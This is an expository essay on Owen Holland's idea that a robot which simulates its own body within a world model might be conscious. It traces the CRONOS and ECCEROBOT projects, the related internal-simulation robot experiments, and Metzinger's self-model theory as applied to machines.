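# Owen Holland's self-simulating robots as a route to machine consciousness

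## Owen Holland, machine consciousness and the idea of an internal model

Owen Holland (born 1947) is a British roboticist who set out to build a conscious machine. He argued that a robot able to act well on its own would have to simulate its own body inside a simulation of its surroundings, so that it could try out an action before doing it. He suggested that the robot's model of itself might then be conscious. The CRONOS project (2004 to 2007) then built a robot with human-like bones and tendons, along with a physics simulation of it, and the ECCEROBOT project (2009 to 2011) developed the body and its control.

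Testing Holland's idea is partly a matter of engineering, of whether the robots got as far as simulating themselves and acting on the result. Testing for consciousness is harder, because a robot could do all of that and there might still be no reason to think it experienced anything. In *I think, therefore…*, a look back at CRONOS for the magazine Engineering and Technology, Evans-Pughe (2009) found that "no conspicuously conscious form of machine life" had come out of the laboratory. Holland told her that his team had spent most of its time on infrastructure, and was ready to turn the system loose and see what it did only a year after the project officially ended. So in 2009 the idea that such a robot could be conscious was closer to untested than to refuted.

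### Holland and the 2001 workshop

Holland came to machine consciousness indirectly. According to the biography accompanying his NASA talk *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?* (2006), he trained as a production engineer, took a psychology degree at Nottingham in 1969, taught experimental methods at Edinburgh and then returned to engineering, first in telecoms and later in precision measurement. He began working on robots in 1988, when he took up behaviour-based robotics, an approach in which a machine's behaviour arises from simple reactions to what it senses, largely without internal models. He later worked on a prosthetic hand, groups of cooperating robots and swarms of small helicopters. He also found and restored one of the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter, a pioneer of cybernetics, had built in the mid-twentieth century.

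Holland's advocacy of internal models is a little odd, given his years of work with reactive robots. Presumably that work had shown him their limits. In the slides for a 2004 lecture, *Computation, cognition, and control*, he wrote that purely reactive mechanisms cannot match what humans achieve through internal models in the higher-level control of behaviour.

He first presented the idea to the people who would form the field of machine consciousness, which tries to build conscious machines or to model consciousness by building machines. In May 2001 the Swartz Foundation, a private funder of neuroscience, brought some twenty scientists, engineers and philosophers to the Banbury Center on Long Island for three days. *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (Swartz Foundation, 2001), the meeting's programme, lists five organisers: Holland, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the philosopher David Chalmers,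 the Caltech engineer Rod Goodman and Jerry Swartz.

Holland and Goodman gave a talk there titled *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?* They noted that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the intelligent ones. In engineering, the most capable controllers use a model to predict the effects of their actions and keep that model up to date. Holland and Goodman suggested that something in the structure of such controllers might make consciousness possible. They planned to put a simple robot in a simple environment, make the environment steadily harder, give the robot more power to build and use models, and watch its inner workings for anything resembling a conscious phenomenon. They expected the decisive stage to come when the robot's single model of the world split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot.

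At the end of the workshop, Koch asked who would answer yes to the question in its title, and all but one person raised their hands. Holland described the vote in his *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to a special issue of the Journal of Consciousness Studies, and took it as a sign that machine consciousness had become a real possibility. He admitted that nobody had asked the question at the start, so nobody knew whether the three days had changed any minds.

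Koch wrote up the meeting in the Swartz Foundation's *Final Report of the Workshop* (2001). The vote showed only that almost all participants agreed that no known law of nature forbids subjective feelings in an artefact. Many participants thought a conscious machine would need a sense of self and an ability to reason about itself. Others replied that no such function would, by itself, produce a feeling.

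One participant, the philosopher Eric Dietrich, wrote in *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* that whatever physical process anyone proposed as the basis of consciousness, it was always possible to imagine a computer running that process without being conscious. He thought machines can be conscious, but that people might find the right process and be unable to recognise it, because being conscious brings with it the intuition that experience is separate from mechanism. Dietrich considered selfhood as mysterious as consciousness itself. A self-model in Holland's sense is not mysterious, since it is a piece of control machinery, but that makes it easy to imagine a robot running one without being conscious.

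The 2003 special issue collected several of the workshop's contributions. The contributors had different ideas of what machine consciousness would be. In *Consciousness in meme machines* (2003), for example, the psychologist Susan Blackmore treated human-like consciousness as an illusion that a machine capable of imitation would also acquire. Holland and Goodman begin their own paper, *Robots with internal models* (2003), by cheerfully admitting that they are engineers, that they would like to build a conscious machine, and that engineers are not taught consciousness studies. They declined to define consciousness, citing Francis Crick's warning that a premature definition does more harm than good.

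### What would count as a conscious machine

That is a reasonable way to begin a project, but it becomes awkward later, when someone asks whether the machine is conscious. The difficulty is with phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Coffee, for example, has a taste for the person drinking it. A machine could measure the bitterness, attend to it, plan to add sugar and report all this in English, and we still wouldn't know whether it experienced any taste. Planning, attention and report are functional abilities, which an engineer can specify and test. Chalmers calls explaining these abilities the easy problem of consciousness and explaining experience the hard problem.

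David Gamez, a computer scientist who worked on CRONOS, suggests in his review of the field, *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008), that even in people some fairly organised behaviour can occur without consciousness. He cites a case from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A man talking to Damasio stopped in mid-sentence, his face blank, as a seizure began. He drank from a cup of coffee, touched a vase and walked to the door, without answering anything Damasio asked. Then his expression came back and he said "What?" Gamez adds that such behaviour is stereotyped and that more complex activity, such as conversation, may need consciousness in humans.

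Gamez divides research on machine consciousness into four areas:

- MC1 covers machines with the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness in people. An attempt to pass the Turing test belongs here, even if the program works from an enormous lookup table.
- MC2 covers machines with the cognitive characteristics that go with consciousness, such as imagination, emotion, or an internal model of the body and its environment.
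- MC3 covers machines with an architecture that somebody claims to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness. The best-known candidate is Bernard Baars's global workspace, in which many separate processes compete to broadcast their information to all the others.
- MC4 covers machines that are phenomenally conscious.

MC1 machines behave as if they were conscious, MC2 and MC3 machines model consciousness, and only MC4 machines are conscious. Success in one area does not guarantee success in the next. Gamez remarks that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold, and it can likewise model fear without being afraid. MC4 does not require the other three either. If Chalmers is right that even a thermostat may have some very simple experience, a machine with no interesting behaviour or architecture could be MC4.

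The scheme also helps show which categories an objection affects. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding any of them, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for a mind. If he is right, his argument casts doubt on MC4 for ordinary computers but does not affect MC1 to MC3.

Gamez places CRONOS across MC2, MC3 and MC4, but the MC4 label is questionable. He bases it on Holland's claim that internal models may be a cause or correlate of consciousness in humans, which is nearly how he defines MC3. MC4 requires the further claim that a robot with models of this kind would itself have experiences. Holland and Goodman made that claim in 2001, when they speculated that the self-model would "turn out to be a conscious entity". By 2007, in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, Holland was writing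 that the self-model might offer "a useful analogue of a conscious entity". This claim is much safer, because it could be true of a robot that has no experiences.

### Internal models and a cup of coffee

Holland used the phrase "internal model" to mean a working model, one that can be run. A photograph of a table represents the table, but nobody can push a cup across the photograph and see what happens. Holland's lecture slides describe a structure that represents a state of the world. When a process representing an action operates on that structure, the result represents the action's consequences.

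Take someone reaching across a table for a full cup of coffee with a milk jug in the way. Her world model is her internal model of the surroundings: where the cup and the jug stand, that the jug is tall, that a full cup spills when it tips. Her self-model is her internal model of herself, above all of her body: how long her arm is, how the elbow bends, where her hand is now. A forward model predicts. It takes the present state and a command to the muscles and gives the state that should follow, which one can write as

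ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t))

where s(t) is the state at time t, u(t) is the motor command, f is the forward model and ŝ(t+1) is the predicted next state. Engineers also speak of an inverse model, which runs the other way, from the state she wants to the command that would bring it about.

A forward model can help guide a movement already under way. Signals from the arm reach the brain too late to steer a fast reach, so predicting them allows earlier correction. Holland cited work by Ito, Kawato, Wolpert and other neuroscientists for the view that the brain does this. A forward model can also be used without moving. If each predicted state is fed back into the model with the next command, the model produces a whole imagined reach while the arm stays still. If a person's sleeve catches a jug in the imagined reach, she can plan to go round it. This is internal self-simulation, running the self-model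 inside the world model to see what an action would lead to, and Holland's argument depends on it. Evidence that the brain predicts during movement lends the argument some support, but a system could make those predictions without being able to simulate whole actions in advance.

The idea of an internal model is much older than Holland's kind of robotics. Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who died in 1945, proposed it in his only book, *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He used "model" to mean any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. A model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, but it added up oscillations of different frequencies in the way the tide does, and so gave the height of the water at any moment.

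Craik thought reasoning works the same way, in three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge from her calculations. This is cheaper and safer than building a row of bridges and sending a train over each to see which ones hold. Craik then made the same claim about living things in general. An organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of the outside world and its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise.

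He wrote that every working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere. This matters a good deal for a robot that is about to act on its model's predictions. He did not claim that the small-scale model is itself conscious. He did suppose that matter becomes conscious when it has the right physical organisation, but he called such thoughts remote speculations.

Holland made one change to Craik's proposal, in which an organism has a model of reality and of its own possible actions. In the 2007 paper, Holland argued that the best way to represent those actions might be to have a model of the agent interact with a model of reality. Unlike a list of possible actions, this version includes the agent that performs them, which allowed Holland to connect Craik to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose theory explains the conscious self as a model that the system cannot recognise as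 a model.

Some readers rejected the whole approach immediately. When the press reported the CRONOS grant in August 2003, *Grant for Consciousness* (2003), a post on Joho the Blog, said that the most persistent error in artificial intelligence is to think that consciousness consists of an internal representation of the world. The post is a few lines long and gives no argument, and its criticism doesn't quite fit Holland, who emphasized the model of the self. But adding a model of the self to a model of the world will not persuade anyone who thinks consciousness can't consist of representations of any kind.

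### From the first talk to the end of ECCEROBOT

- May 2001: Holland and Goodman present the idea at the Banbury Center workshop, at the Swartz Foundation's expense. In October Holland joins the University of Essex.
- 2003: The special issue appears. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, backs the conscious robot with £493,290 from its Adventure Fund for risky research. According to Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004), only 13 of almost 700 applications succeeded, and Holland warned of "quite a high risk of failure".
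- 1 April 2004: CRONOS starts. Holland's group at Essex builds the robot, while psychologists at the University of Bristol under Tom Troscianko work on its vision.
- 2007: CRONOS ends, in April according to the web page *CRONOS Project* and in July according to Gamez.
- 1 January 2009: ECCEROBOT starts under the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme. Holland coordinates it from the University of Sussex, with partners in Munich, Zurich and Belgrade and a company, The Robot Studio, which Rob Knight, the builder of CRONOS, had set up in France. Evans-Pughe writes of a €3 million EU grant, but the funding data in *ECCEROBOT* give that as roughly the total cost, of which the EU paid €2,334,875.
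- 31 December 2011: ECCEROBOT ends.

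## Why an autonomous robot would need to simulate itself

Holland's case for giving a robot a self-model starts as an argument about control, and one can accept it without holding any view about consciousness. He developed it with Goodman in their 2001 talk and 2003 paper, then gave it a more general form in 2004, in his lecture and in a chapter called *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*. It goes roughly like this:

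1. The most capable controllers that engineers build are predictive and model-based, and intelligent animals probably have controllers of the same kind.
2. A robot with a mission in a complex, changing, partly unknown and hostile place cannot get by on ready-made responses. Nobody can program it for every contingency, and it cannot learn from experience what every action leads to in every contingency. It has to predict the results of actions, including some it has never tried, judge how far each result would help the mission, and pick a fairly good one.
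3. One way to predict the result of an untried action is to simulate it. The robot affects the world only through its body, and the world affects the mission only by affecting that body. The simulation therefore has to cover both, as far as they matter to the mission.
4. Body and world are very different things to model. The body is always present, changes slowly and mostly moves when commanded. The robot can observe only the part of the world nearby, which changes by itself and may contain unknown objects in unknown places.
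5. So the likely design has a model of the body and a separate model of the world, and the two interact.

This summary makes the argument look tighter than Holland claimed it was. In the lecture he answered "No" to preprogramming and exhaustive learning, but only "Maybe" to prediction. He also allowed that a robot might predict "directly - somehow", without simulating anything. In the chapter he concluded only that the architecture was likely to contain two models.

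The analogy with engineering in premise 1 supports less than it seems to. In a later chapter with the same title as Holland and Goodman's paper, *Robots with internal models*, the roboticist Alan Winfield points out that the internal model in control theory covers only the "plant", the machine under control. It is typically a set of differential equations that includes the surroundings only as certain outside disturbances. Control engineers therefore have plenty of self-models, in a limited sense, but hardly any world models. Holland needed both, and the reason for including a world model in the controller has to come from the difficulty of the mission.

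Premise 3 is also slightly imprecise. If a robot's mission is to keep the plants in a house alive, a plant dying in another room affects the mission without affecting the robot. Holland was thinking of animals, for which food, predators and falling coconuts (his example) matter because of what they do to the body. The plant-tending robot would still benefit from simulation, but much of what it needed to simulate would have little to do with itself.

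Simulation gives the robot the probable outcome of doing Z, or of doing X, Y and Z in turn, but the robot still has to choose an action. If its goal is a specific state, it can simulate different sequences until one ends in that state, then perform that sequence. Most missions don't have such a clear target, so the robot has to evaluate how much each outcome is likely to contribute to the mission, store the result and retrieve it for comparison with the others. Holland labelled this case "MUCH MORE COMPLEX" on his slide.

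He did not ask for the robot to do it well, only for simulating and evaluating to be worth the trouble. If V_s is what the robot achieves by simulating, V_r what it would achieve by merely reacting, and C the cost of simulation in time, energy, development and equipment, his condition comes to

V_s − C > V_r

The robot needn't search every possibility or calculate the value of each outcome perfectly, but it must be quick. In a simple and stable place, V_s may hardly exceed V_r, and then the model isn't worth building. Holland's argument therefore depends heavily on the world being difficult.

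### Behaviour-based robotics and the case against models

Holland was arguing against the tradition he had worked in, which was sceptical of giving robots internal models of the world. In the older style of artificial intelligence, a robot had a set of goals, a symbolic description of the world and a search procedure for finding actions that would lead from its present state to a goal. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who became the best-known critic of this approach, wanted to remove the description. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) recount in *Internal simulation of perception* that one of his central tenets was "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks again whenever it needs to know something has no description to keep up to date. Many robots built this way did well at tasks they could solve by reacting to what they sensed. Embodied AI, which treats the body as part of what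 makes a system intelligent, generally rejected world models for the same reasons.

Holland knew how much simple reactions can do, and his lecture gives an example that Brooks might have chosen. Several robots share a walled arena with many small objects and must gather the objects into a single pile. Each robot has three rules, in order of priority: turn away from another robot or the boundary; if pushing more than three objects, reverse and turn at random; otherwise go straight ahead. Holland asked what additional cognitive abilities the robots would need, and then proposed to run them as they were. A robot that pushes its load into a pile is then pushing more than three objects, so it backs off and leaves the load behind. Piles can grow this way even though no robot represents a pile. People can easily think a task requires planning when it doesn't, and Holland's own argument has to avoid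 that mistake.

Holland replied to the critics that models are essential for cognition, that animals use them widely, and that embodied AI already had some good but neglected examples. His chapter cites work by Bartlett Mel and Lynn Andrea Stein. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* (Chella and Macaluso, 2007) describes systems of this kind. In Mel's MURPHY, a neural network controlled a robot arm and could plan its movements offline with an internal simulator. Another robot, MetaToto, built an inner model of its environment and explored it with simulated sensing and movement to plan.

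The more basic difficulty for Brooks is that a robot cannot use the present world as a model of what isn't there. According to Ziemke and colleagues, this matters when a robot has to remember the past, plan the future, or act when its sensors supply too little reliable information. A robot could learn what happens when it drives off a table by trying it, but the fall would wreck it. Some evidence suggests that prediction also helps in ordinary navigation. Ziemke and colleagues cite experiments by Gross's group in which robots that anticipated their sensor readings drove faster and collided less often than reactive ones, mainly because they could start avoiding obstacles much sooner.

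Such evidence counts against a ban on models, but it doesn't support the kind that Brooks attacked. Programmers wrote those models and decided beforehand what each symbol stood for. In Holland and Goodman's experiment, the robot built its model from its own sensor readings and movements.

### The Khepera experiment

According to Gamez, Holland and Goodman programmed a simulated Khepera to follow walls and avoid obstacles. The Khepera is a two-wheeled research robot about 55 mm across, with a ring of infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. As the simulated robot wandered about, a learning method called the Adaptive Resource-Allocating Vector Quantizer (ARAVQ), which Linåker and Niklasson published in 2000, built a model of the robot's experience.

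ARAVQ relies on the repetitiveness of a small robot's experience. At regular intervals it records the sensor readings together with the motor output, and it groups similar records. A robot following a wall keeps about the same speed and distance for a long time, so many records fall into one group. The result is a few groups, called concepts, each representing a stable combination of sensing and action. A long stretch of experience then shrinks to a list of labels and counts, such as "wall on the right while driving straight, forty times; corner while turning left, six times; wall on the right again, thirty times."

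Holland and Goodman could look inside this model using a procedure that Linåker and Niklasson call inversion. Each concept contains a movement and the readings that went with it. The experimenters start at some point on a blank sheet and draw each concept's movement in turn, repeating it for the number of steps counted and marking an obstacle wherever the readings indicate one. The result is a map of the environment as the robot has stored it, which they can compare with the real environment.

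They then examined whether the model was useful. Gamez reports that it could control the simulated robot accurately, process novel or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions. Chella and Macaluso, who describe the system as a neural network, say it could simulate actions and perceptions and anticipate what the robot would sense. In a later experiment that Gamez also reviews, Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke trained a network to predict the next ARAVQ concept and then fed each prediction back in as the next input. The network produced a whole sequence of concepts without any sensing while the robot stayed where it was, and the experimenters could draw the route by inverting the sequence.

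This was a respectable start, and Holland and Goodman did not claim that the robot was conscious, but it was far from the design in premise 5. An ARAVQ concept combines the wall, the sensor that detects it and the turning of the wheels, and no part of the model represents the robot alone. The robot therefore had no separate self-model, and the split that Holland and Goodman had called the key stage did not happen. The experiment also did not show that a robot needs a model, since this one could follow walls and avoid obstacles before it had learned anything.

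### Making the world harder

The Khepera was the first step in the plan Holland and Goodman outlined in 2001 to make a robot's environment steadily harder. In their summary of the talk, they refer to the "induced" splitting of the world model, so they apparently expected the growing difficulty to cause the split.

They gave no mechanism there, but premise 4 suggests one. A robot that only ever sees one arena can store the facts about its wheels and the arena's walls together without any loss. After fifty arenas, it has met the same facts about its wheels fifty times, but the facts about each set of walls only once. A learning system that has to save space or time would then do better to store the facts about the wheels separately. Experiments could test whether a particular learning method would discover this, and it was probably the most testable idea in the programme.

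Holland and Goodman wanted to "spy" on the robot's internal models to detect malfunctions typical of conscious phenomena, as well as functions. Holland's lecture includes a possible example. He cited Ramachandran and Blakeslee's description of a patient born without arms who had apparently normal phantom arms from an early age. Holland took the case to suggest that some of the body model may be innate, but a robot might have a comparable fault if its self-model still included an arm that someone had removed. Such a fault would be good evidence that the robot had a body model distinct from its body, and better evidence than a function its designers had built in. It wouldn't be evidence of experience unless one already thought that phantom limbs in a machine feel like something.

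By 2004 the gradual approach had largely gone. The proposal that won the CRONOS grant was to build a suitably complex robot, embed it in a suitably complex environment, and examine its behaviour and internal processes as it learned to cope with its mission. A funder looking for adventurous research was probably unlikely to pay for fifty arenas. But in CRONOS the engineers supplied the model of the robot, a simulation called SIMNOS, so the project could no longer test whether a single model divides in two under pressure.

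### Planning with one model

Holland's later claims about consciousness all concern the self-model, so it matters whether a robot that plans has to have one. His own lecture includes some evidence that it might not. He described work by Slocum and colleagues on simulated agents with very small neural networks, evolved through repeated selection and mutation. The agents could judge whether an opening was wide enough for their own bodies, and could catch an object blind by predicting where it would be. Nobody gave them a self-model as a separate component, although judging a gap against one's own width seems an obvious use for one.

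The experiments of Ziemke and colleagues bear more directly on internal simulation. They started from Germund Hesslow's hypothesis that thinking is a kind of suppressed behaviour, which Holland had cited as support from neuroscience. Hesslow proposed that the brain prepares an action without carrying it out, and the preparation triggers sensory activity similar to what the action would have caused. This activity sets off the next preparation, and so on. His account requires the system to anticipate what an action will feel or look like, but not to consult an explicit model of the world. Hesslow and his colleagues at Skövde tried to build the smallest robot that worked this way.

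A robot whose predictions are good enough should be able to carry on for a while with its sensors off, using each prediction in place of the next sensor reading. The inspiration for this idea was an experiment by Lee and Thompson, in which people looked around a room and then, with their eyes closed, walked to marked places, avoided obstacles and threw things at targets almost as accurately as when they could see.

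*Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots* (Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke, 2001) describes an attempt at internal simulation that mostly failed. The researchers evolved neural networks for a simulated Khepera robot with eight short-range sensors, selecting first for driving without collisions and then for predicting the sensor readings one time step ahead. They let each of the best predictors drive normally for 200 or 250 steps to pick up some context, then cut off its sensors for ten steps at a time. Without sensor input, the robots started turns too late or turned the wrong way. The networks had learned to predict the side sensors, which were active most of the time in a corridor, but not the front ones. The sensors' range was no greater than the robot's diameter, so the front ones rarely responded, and predicting no change was nearly always a good guess. It was a bad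 guess only when the robot was approaching a wall and needed the prediction to turn in time.

For the later experiments, Ziemke and colleagues gave the robot a sensor with a range of about 30 cm and a simpler world, a loop of four equal corridors. The robot could not see the walls at all, only four rods standing beyond the corridor ends. It had two networks. A sensorimotor network turned readings into wheel speeds, and a prediction network took the readings and the wheel speeds and produced the next readings. They evolved the sensorimotor network first, scoring it at each time step by

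f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels, on a scale from 0 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). The formula works out as twice the speed of the slower wheel, so a robot scores best by driving fast and straight for as long as it can. They then evolved the prediction network by the same score, with the robot driving blind. The accuracy of its predictions no longer counted for anything.

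The best robots could drive a full round of the loop on predictions alone, which took more than 100 time steps and four well-timed turns, and some continued for hundreds of steps. The blind path was almost the same as the sighted one, yet the predicted readings looked very little like real readings. Ziemke and colleagues examined how one robot timed its turns. With its sensors on, it turned when it lost sight of a rod. It didn't have that signal when blind, so it used the predicted readings to count the steps until the next turn, because its networks had no memory of their own. Different units inside the network controlled the turn in the two conditions, and the turn took five steps with the sensors on and four when blind.

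The experimenters reasonably wondered whether this was a simulation of perception. The robot had found a way to keep time that happened to pass through its sensory inputs. Many blind runs eventually ended in collisions. In one, the robot turned too early. When the experimenters repeated that run without walls, the robot traced the shape of the loop fairly well, but in slightly the wrong place.

Even so, the result challenges the view that running on predictions takes two models. The prediction network is a single forward model, and no part of it represents the robot's body or the corridors. Svensson, Morse and Ziemke later developed the view, in *Representation as Internal Simulation* (2009), that an agent's inner world may consist, at least partly, of simulated perception and action. On that view, a robot could have an inner world without a self-model in Holland's sense.

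The blind Khepera simulated one course of action while performing it, but it did not plan, because it never compared alternatives. Shanahan, at Imperial College London, designed a system that came closer to planning. It anticipated the results of actions by internally simulating its interaction with the environment, and used something like emotion to choose among them. In the version that Gamez reviews, a simulated Khepera with a camera learned to like cylinders of some colours and dislike others. It could then explore where a possible action would lead and avoid one with an unpleasant result, even if its immediate reaction would have been to go ahead. The predictions came from a part of the system that associated motor outputs with the sensory input that would follow. Gamez describes no separate model of the body, so planning seems possible without one, at least on a small scale.

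There is a general reason for this. The forward model ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)) treats the state s as a whole. Suppose that s consists of a body state b and a world state w. The divided version is then

b̂(t+1) = g(b(t), w(t), u(t))

ŵ(t+1) = h(w(t), b(t))

where g is the self-model and h the world model, and each takes account of the other's state because bodies and objects push on each other. But g and h together are just one way of writing f. Whatever two interacting models can predict, a single model can predict as well, so a robot never needs the split in order to get the right answer.

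The split makes learning and repair easier. If the robot gets a longer arm, only g has to change, and if it meets a new kind of object, only h does. A robot that must carry four loads in twenty rooms has eighty combinations to learn if it treats loads and rooms together, but only twenty-four things to learn if it can treat them separately. This reduction depends on body and world affecting each other in a limited number of ways, such as contact, so that what the robot learns about a load in one room holds in the next. The blind Khepera lacked this flexibility because its step count fitted one loop, and a longer corridor would presumably have made it mistime every turn.

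Premise 5 is therefore plausible as a claim about good engineering in difficult places, which is mostly how Holland put it. Later robots with explicit simulations support it only in part. Chella and Macaluso built Cicerobot, a guide for the archaeological museum in Agrigento, with a 3D simulator containing both the museum and the robot itself. The simulator predicted what the camera should see, and the robot used any mismatch to correct its estimate of where it was. Cicerobot followed its tour more precisely this way than when it relied on wheel measurements alone. However, relying on wheel measurements alone also meant losing the correction from the camera, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of self-simulation. The simulated robot was also little more than a position and a viewpoint.

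Winfield's small robots are a somewhat better case. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), they could simulate their own and others' future actions, and one used this ability to keep a second robot, which stood in for a human, from harm. A robot whose self-model is a separate component can use the same machinery to predict other robots of its kind. Holland does not mention this use in his argument, which concerns a single agent and its mission.

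Holland's remaining evidence was about humans. He quoted Ramachandran and Blakeslee, who said that for you to know you can't lift a truck, your brain must represent your body within its representation of the world. The brain may do this, but that is weak evidence about what a good controller needs, because evolution doesn't always optimise, as Holland himself had said earlier in the same lecture. His example was the Huon tree kangaroo, which lives in trees but belongs to a family well adapted to hopping across plains. It has evolved claws that grip bark and hind legs that move separately, and it manages to live in trees, but a designer of tree-dwelling animals wouldn't start with a kangaroo.

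## From a self-model to a conscious self

A robot could plan its actions with a self-model and experience nothing, so Holland needed a separate reason to think that the self-model might be conscious. He hardly had one in 2001, when his and Goodman's speculation that the self-model would be conscious rested mainly on the link they saw between intelligence and suspected consciousness in animals.

This is a correlation between intelligence and people's suspicions, which may not be worth much. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that humans readily assume consciousness and intelligence go together because they know they are conscious and think they are intelligent. Holland himself later dropped most of the connection, writing in a 2017 comment on the blog Conscious Entities that he didn't think the two had much in common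 beyond their dependence on modelling.

In a 2004 lecture, Holland gave a better reason, which he took from Richard Dawkins. In 1976 Dawkins wondered whether consciousness arises when the brain's simulation of the world becomes so complete that it has to include a model of itself. Holland suggested that it include "a model of the whole machine" instead. This suits a roboticist, because a body is much easier to model than a brain, but it changes the idea. Dawkins seems to have meant a brain that models its own workings, whereas Holland's robot would mainly model its arms and legs.

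He then stated his hypothesis more boldly than in 2001, saying that in humans, and perhaps in some animals, the self-model is conscious and the agent itself is not. When the woman reaches for her coffee, her brain sends commands to her arm. As the arm moves, the brain updates her self-model to show it moving and her world model to show the cup getting closer. According to Holland, the contents of her consciousness are the effects of all this on the self-model. The self-model doesn't move the arm, but it attributes the movement to itself. He thought the peculiarities of consciousness were simply the natural characteristics of such a system.

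Clinical cases give some support to the part about agency. In *Being No One*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Metzinger (2004) describes patients with one hand that unbuttons a shirt as fast as the other buttons it. The movements clearly have a goal, but the patient doesn't feel that he started them. At a Frankfurt psychiatric institute, Metzinger heard of a patient who stood at the window all day, believing that he was making the sun move. The feeling of control can therefore be missing when the brain is in control, and present when it isn't. The brain has to produce that feeling somehow, and a self-model is a reasonable place to look for the mechanism. But these cases don't show that the self-model is what has the experience.

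Holland's bold version, in which the self-model is conscious and the agent is not, also has an odd consequence. The robot's body would matter only because it keeps the model up to date, and a simulation like SIMNOS might be conscious on a computer by itself. By 2007, in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, he was calling the self-model only a possible analogue of a conscious entity. An analogue in Craik's sense need not be conscious to model something that is, just as Kelvin's pulleys modelled the tide very well without containing water. Holland (2008), in *Control and Consciousness in the Animal and the Machine*, called control and consciousness two very different areas that self-models might link.

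### Metzinger's self-model theory

Holland took most of his account of consciousness from Metzinger. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) claims that selves do not exist. He wants to explain the experience of being a self, which people do have. Closer To Truth's *Metzinger's No-Self Representational Theory of Subjectivity* quotes him as describing the phenomenal self as the content of a "transparent self-model".

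A pattern of brain activity carries a representation, much as ink on paper carries a map of a town, and the content is what the pattern represents. Metzinger proposes that the brain builds a model of the whole organism and places it at the centre of a single model of the world. The part of the self-model that the brain integrates in this way is the phenomenal self-model, and its content is how the organism appears to itself. The organism switches this model on when it wakes up, because it then has to coordinate its senses and movements, for example to get to the refrigerator.

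One of Metzinger's main examples is an experiment by Ramachandran on people who still feel an arm they have lost. Sometimes the phantom arm feels paralysed for years. Ramachandran had such patients put their good arm into a box with a mirror down the middle, so that its reflection appeared where the missing arm would be. When a patient moved the good arm and watched the mirror, he felt the phantom move too, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. There was no second arm, and Metzinger says that what moved was the phenomenal self-model.

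Metzinger also insists that the organism has the experience. The self-model determines what the organism experiences itself as being; it is not a little man in the head. This is quite different from saying that the model is conscious and the agent is not. Holland's 2007 and 2008 papers, which draw a parallel with Metzinger's theory, are more defensible on this point than his lecture.

The theory must also explain why the brain puts the self-model at the centre, rather than its model of the cup. Metzinger's answer is that only the self-model has a permanent source of input from inside the body. One candidate for this source is an inborn part of the body image. Another comes from Damasio's work on the regulation of the body, which Holland also used. As Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance explain in *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness* (2005), Damasio thinks that a basic "core" consciousness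 emerges when an organism can detect that a stimulus has changed the state of its body. For example, the smell of coffee alters the woman's pulse, and her brain represents the coffee, her body and the coffee's effect on her body. Holland quoted a review in which Douglas Watt stressed that the brain has to represent this interaction as well as the object and the self. That fits well with a self-model and a world model that affect each other. But Damasio was mostly concerned with the internal conditions that keep an organism alive, while Holland was mostly concerned with bones, joints and movement. A robot's closest equivalent to Damasio's body state might be its battery level or the temperature of its motors, and it could plan a reach without representing either.

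### What transparency would mean in a robot

For Metzinger, a representation is transparent when introspection reaches its content but not the processing that produced it. A woman looking at a cup seems to see the cup itself, not an image that her visual system has put together from edges and shadows. She seems to experience her body just as directly, so she feels that she is someone, not that she contains a model of someone. A representation is opaque when she can recognise it as one, as with a photograph.

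Suppose a robot is reaching for the cup, and its self-model contains the entry "elbow at 40 degrees". A program calculated this figure from a sensor in the joint and the last motor command. An engineer could also store which program produced the figure, which readings it used, and that it may be wrong by five degrees. The planning program can then treat the entry as an estimate, which makes the self-model at least partly opaque. If the hand hits the milk jug, the program can assign the self-model a lower confidence and read the sensor again.

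The engineer now deletes the extra information. The planning program receives "elbow at 40 degrees" and uses it as a fact about the elbow, and no other part of the robot has any record that the figure came from a model. If that were enough to make the self-model transparent, transparency would be very easy to achieve. Nobody thinks that a bathroom scale mistakes the number on its dial for a person, though it too has no record that the number is a representation.

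For Metzinger's concept to apply, the robot also needs something like introspection, a process that can select the robot's own internal states and pass them on for reasoning, memory and report. This process must have access to the content of the self-model ("my elbow is bent") but not to the steps that produced it. The robot must also treat that content as its own present condition, at the centre of the single world model that guides everything it does. An engineer could build all this and check it. But Metzinger's concept describes how things seem to a subject that already has experiences. The robot might meet all these requirements, and report that it simply has an arm, without having any experience of the arm.

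A model can also be transparent to a system that has the information that it is using one. Ramachandran's patients knew that they had lost an arm and were looking into a mirror, but they still felt the phantom move. Metzinger presumably believes his own theory and still feels like somebody. Adding the sentence "this is only a model" to the robot's memory, or deleting it, would therefore not change whether its self-model is transparent. That depends on how introspection accesses the model, which theorists disagree about. In *What is transparency?* (2005), Pierre Livet suspected that the term conflates several notions. For example, people can notice gaps in what they perceive, and so be sensitive to the processing behind it, without thinking that a simulator produced what they perceive.

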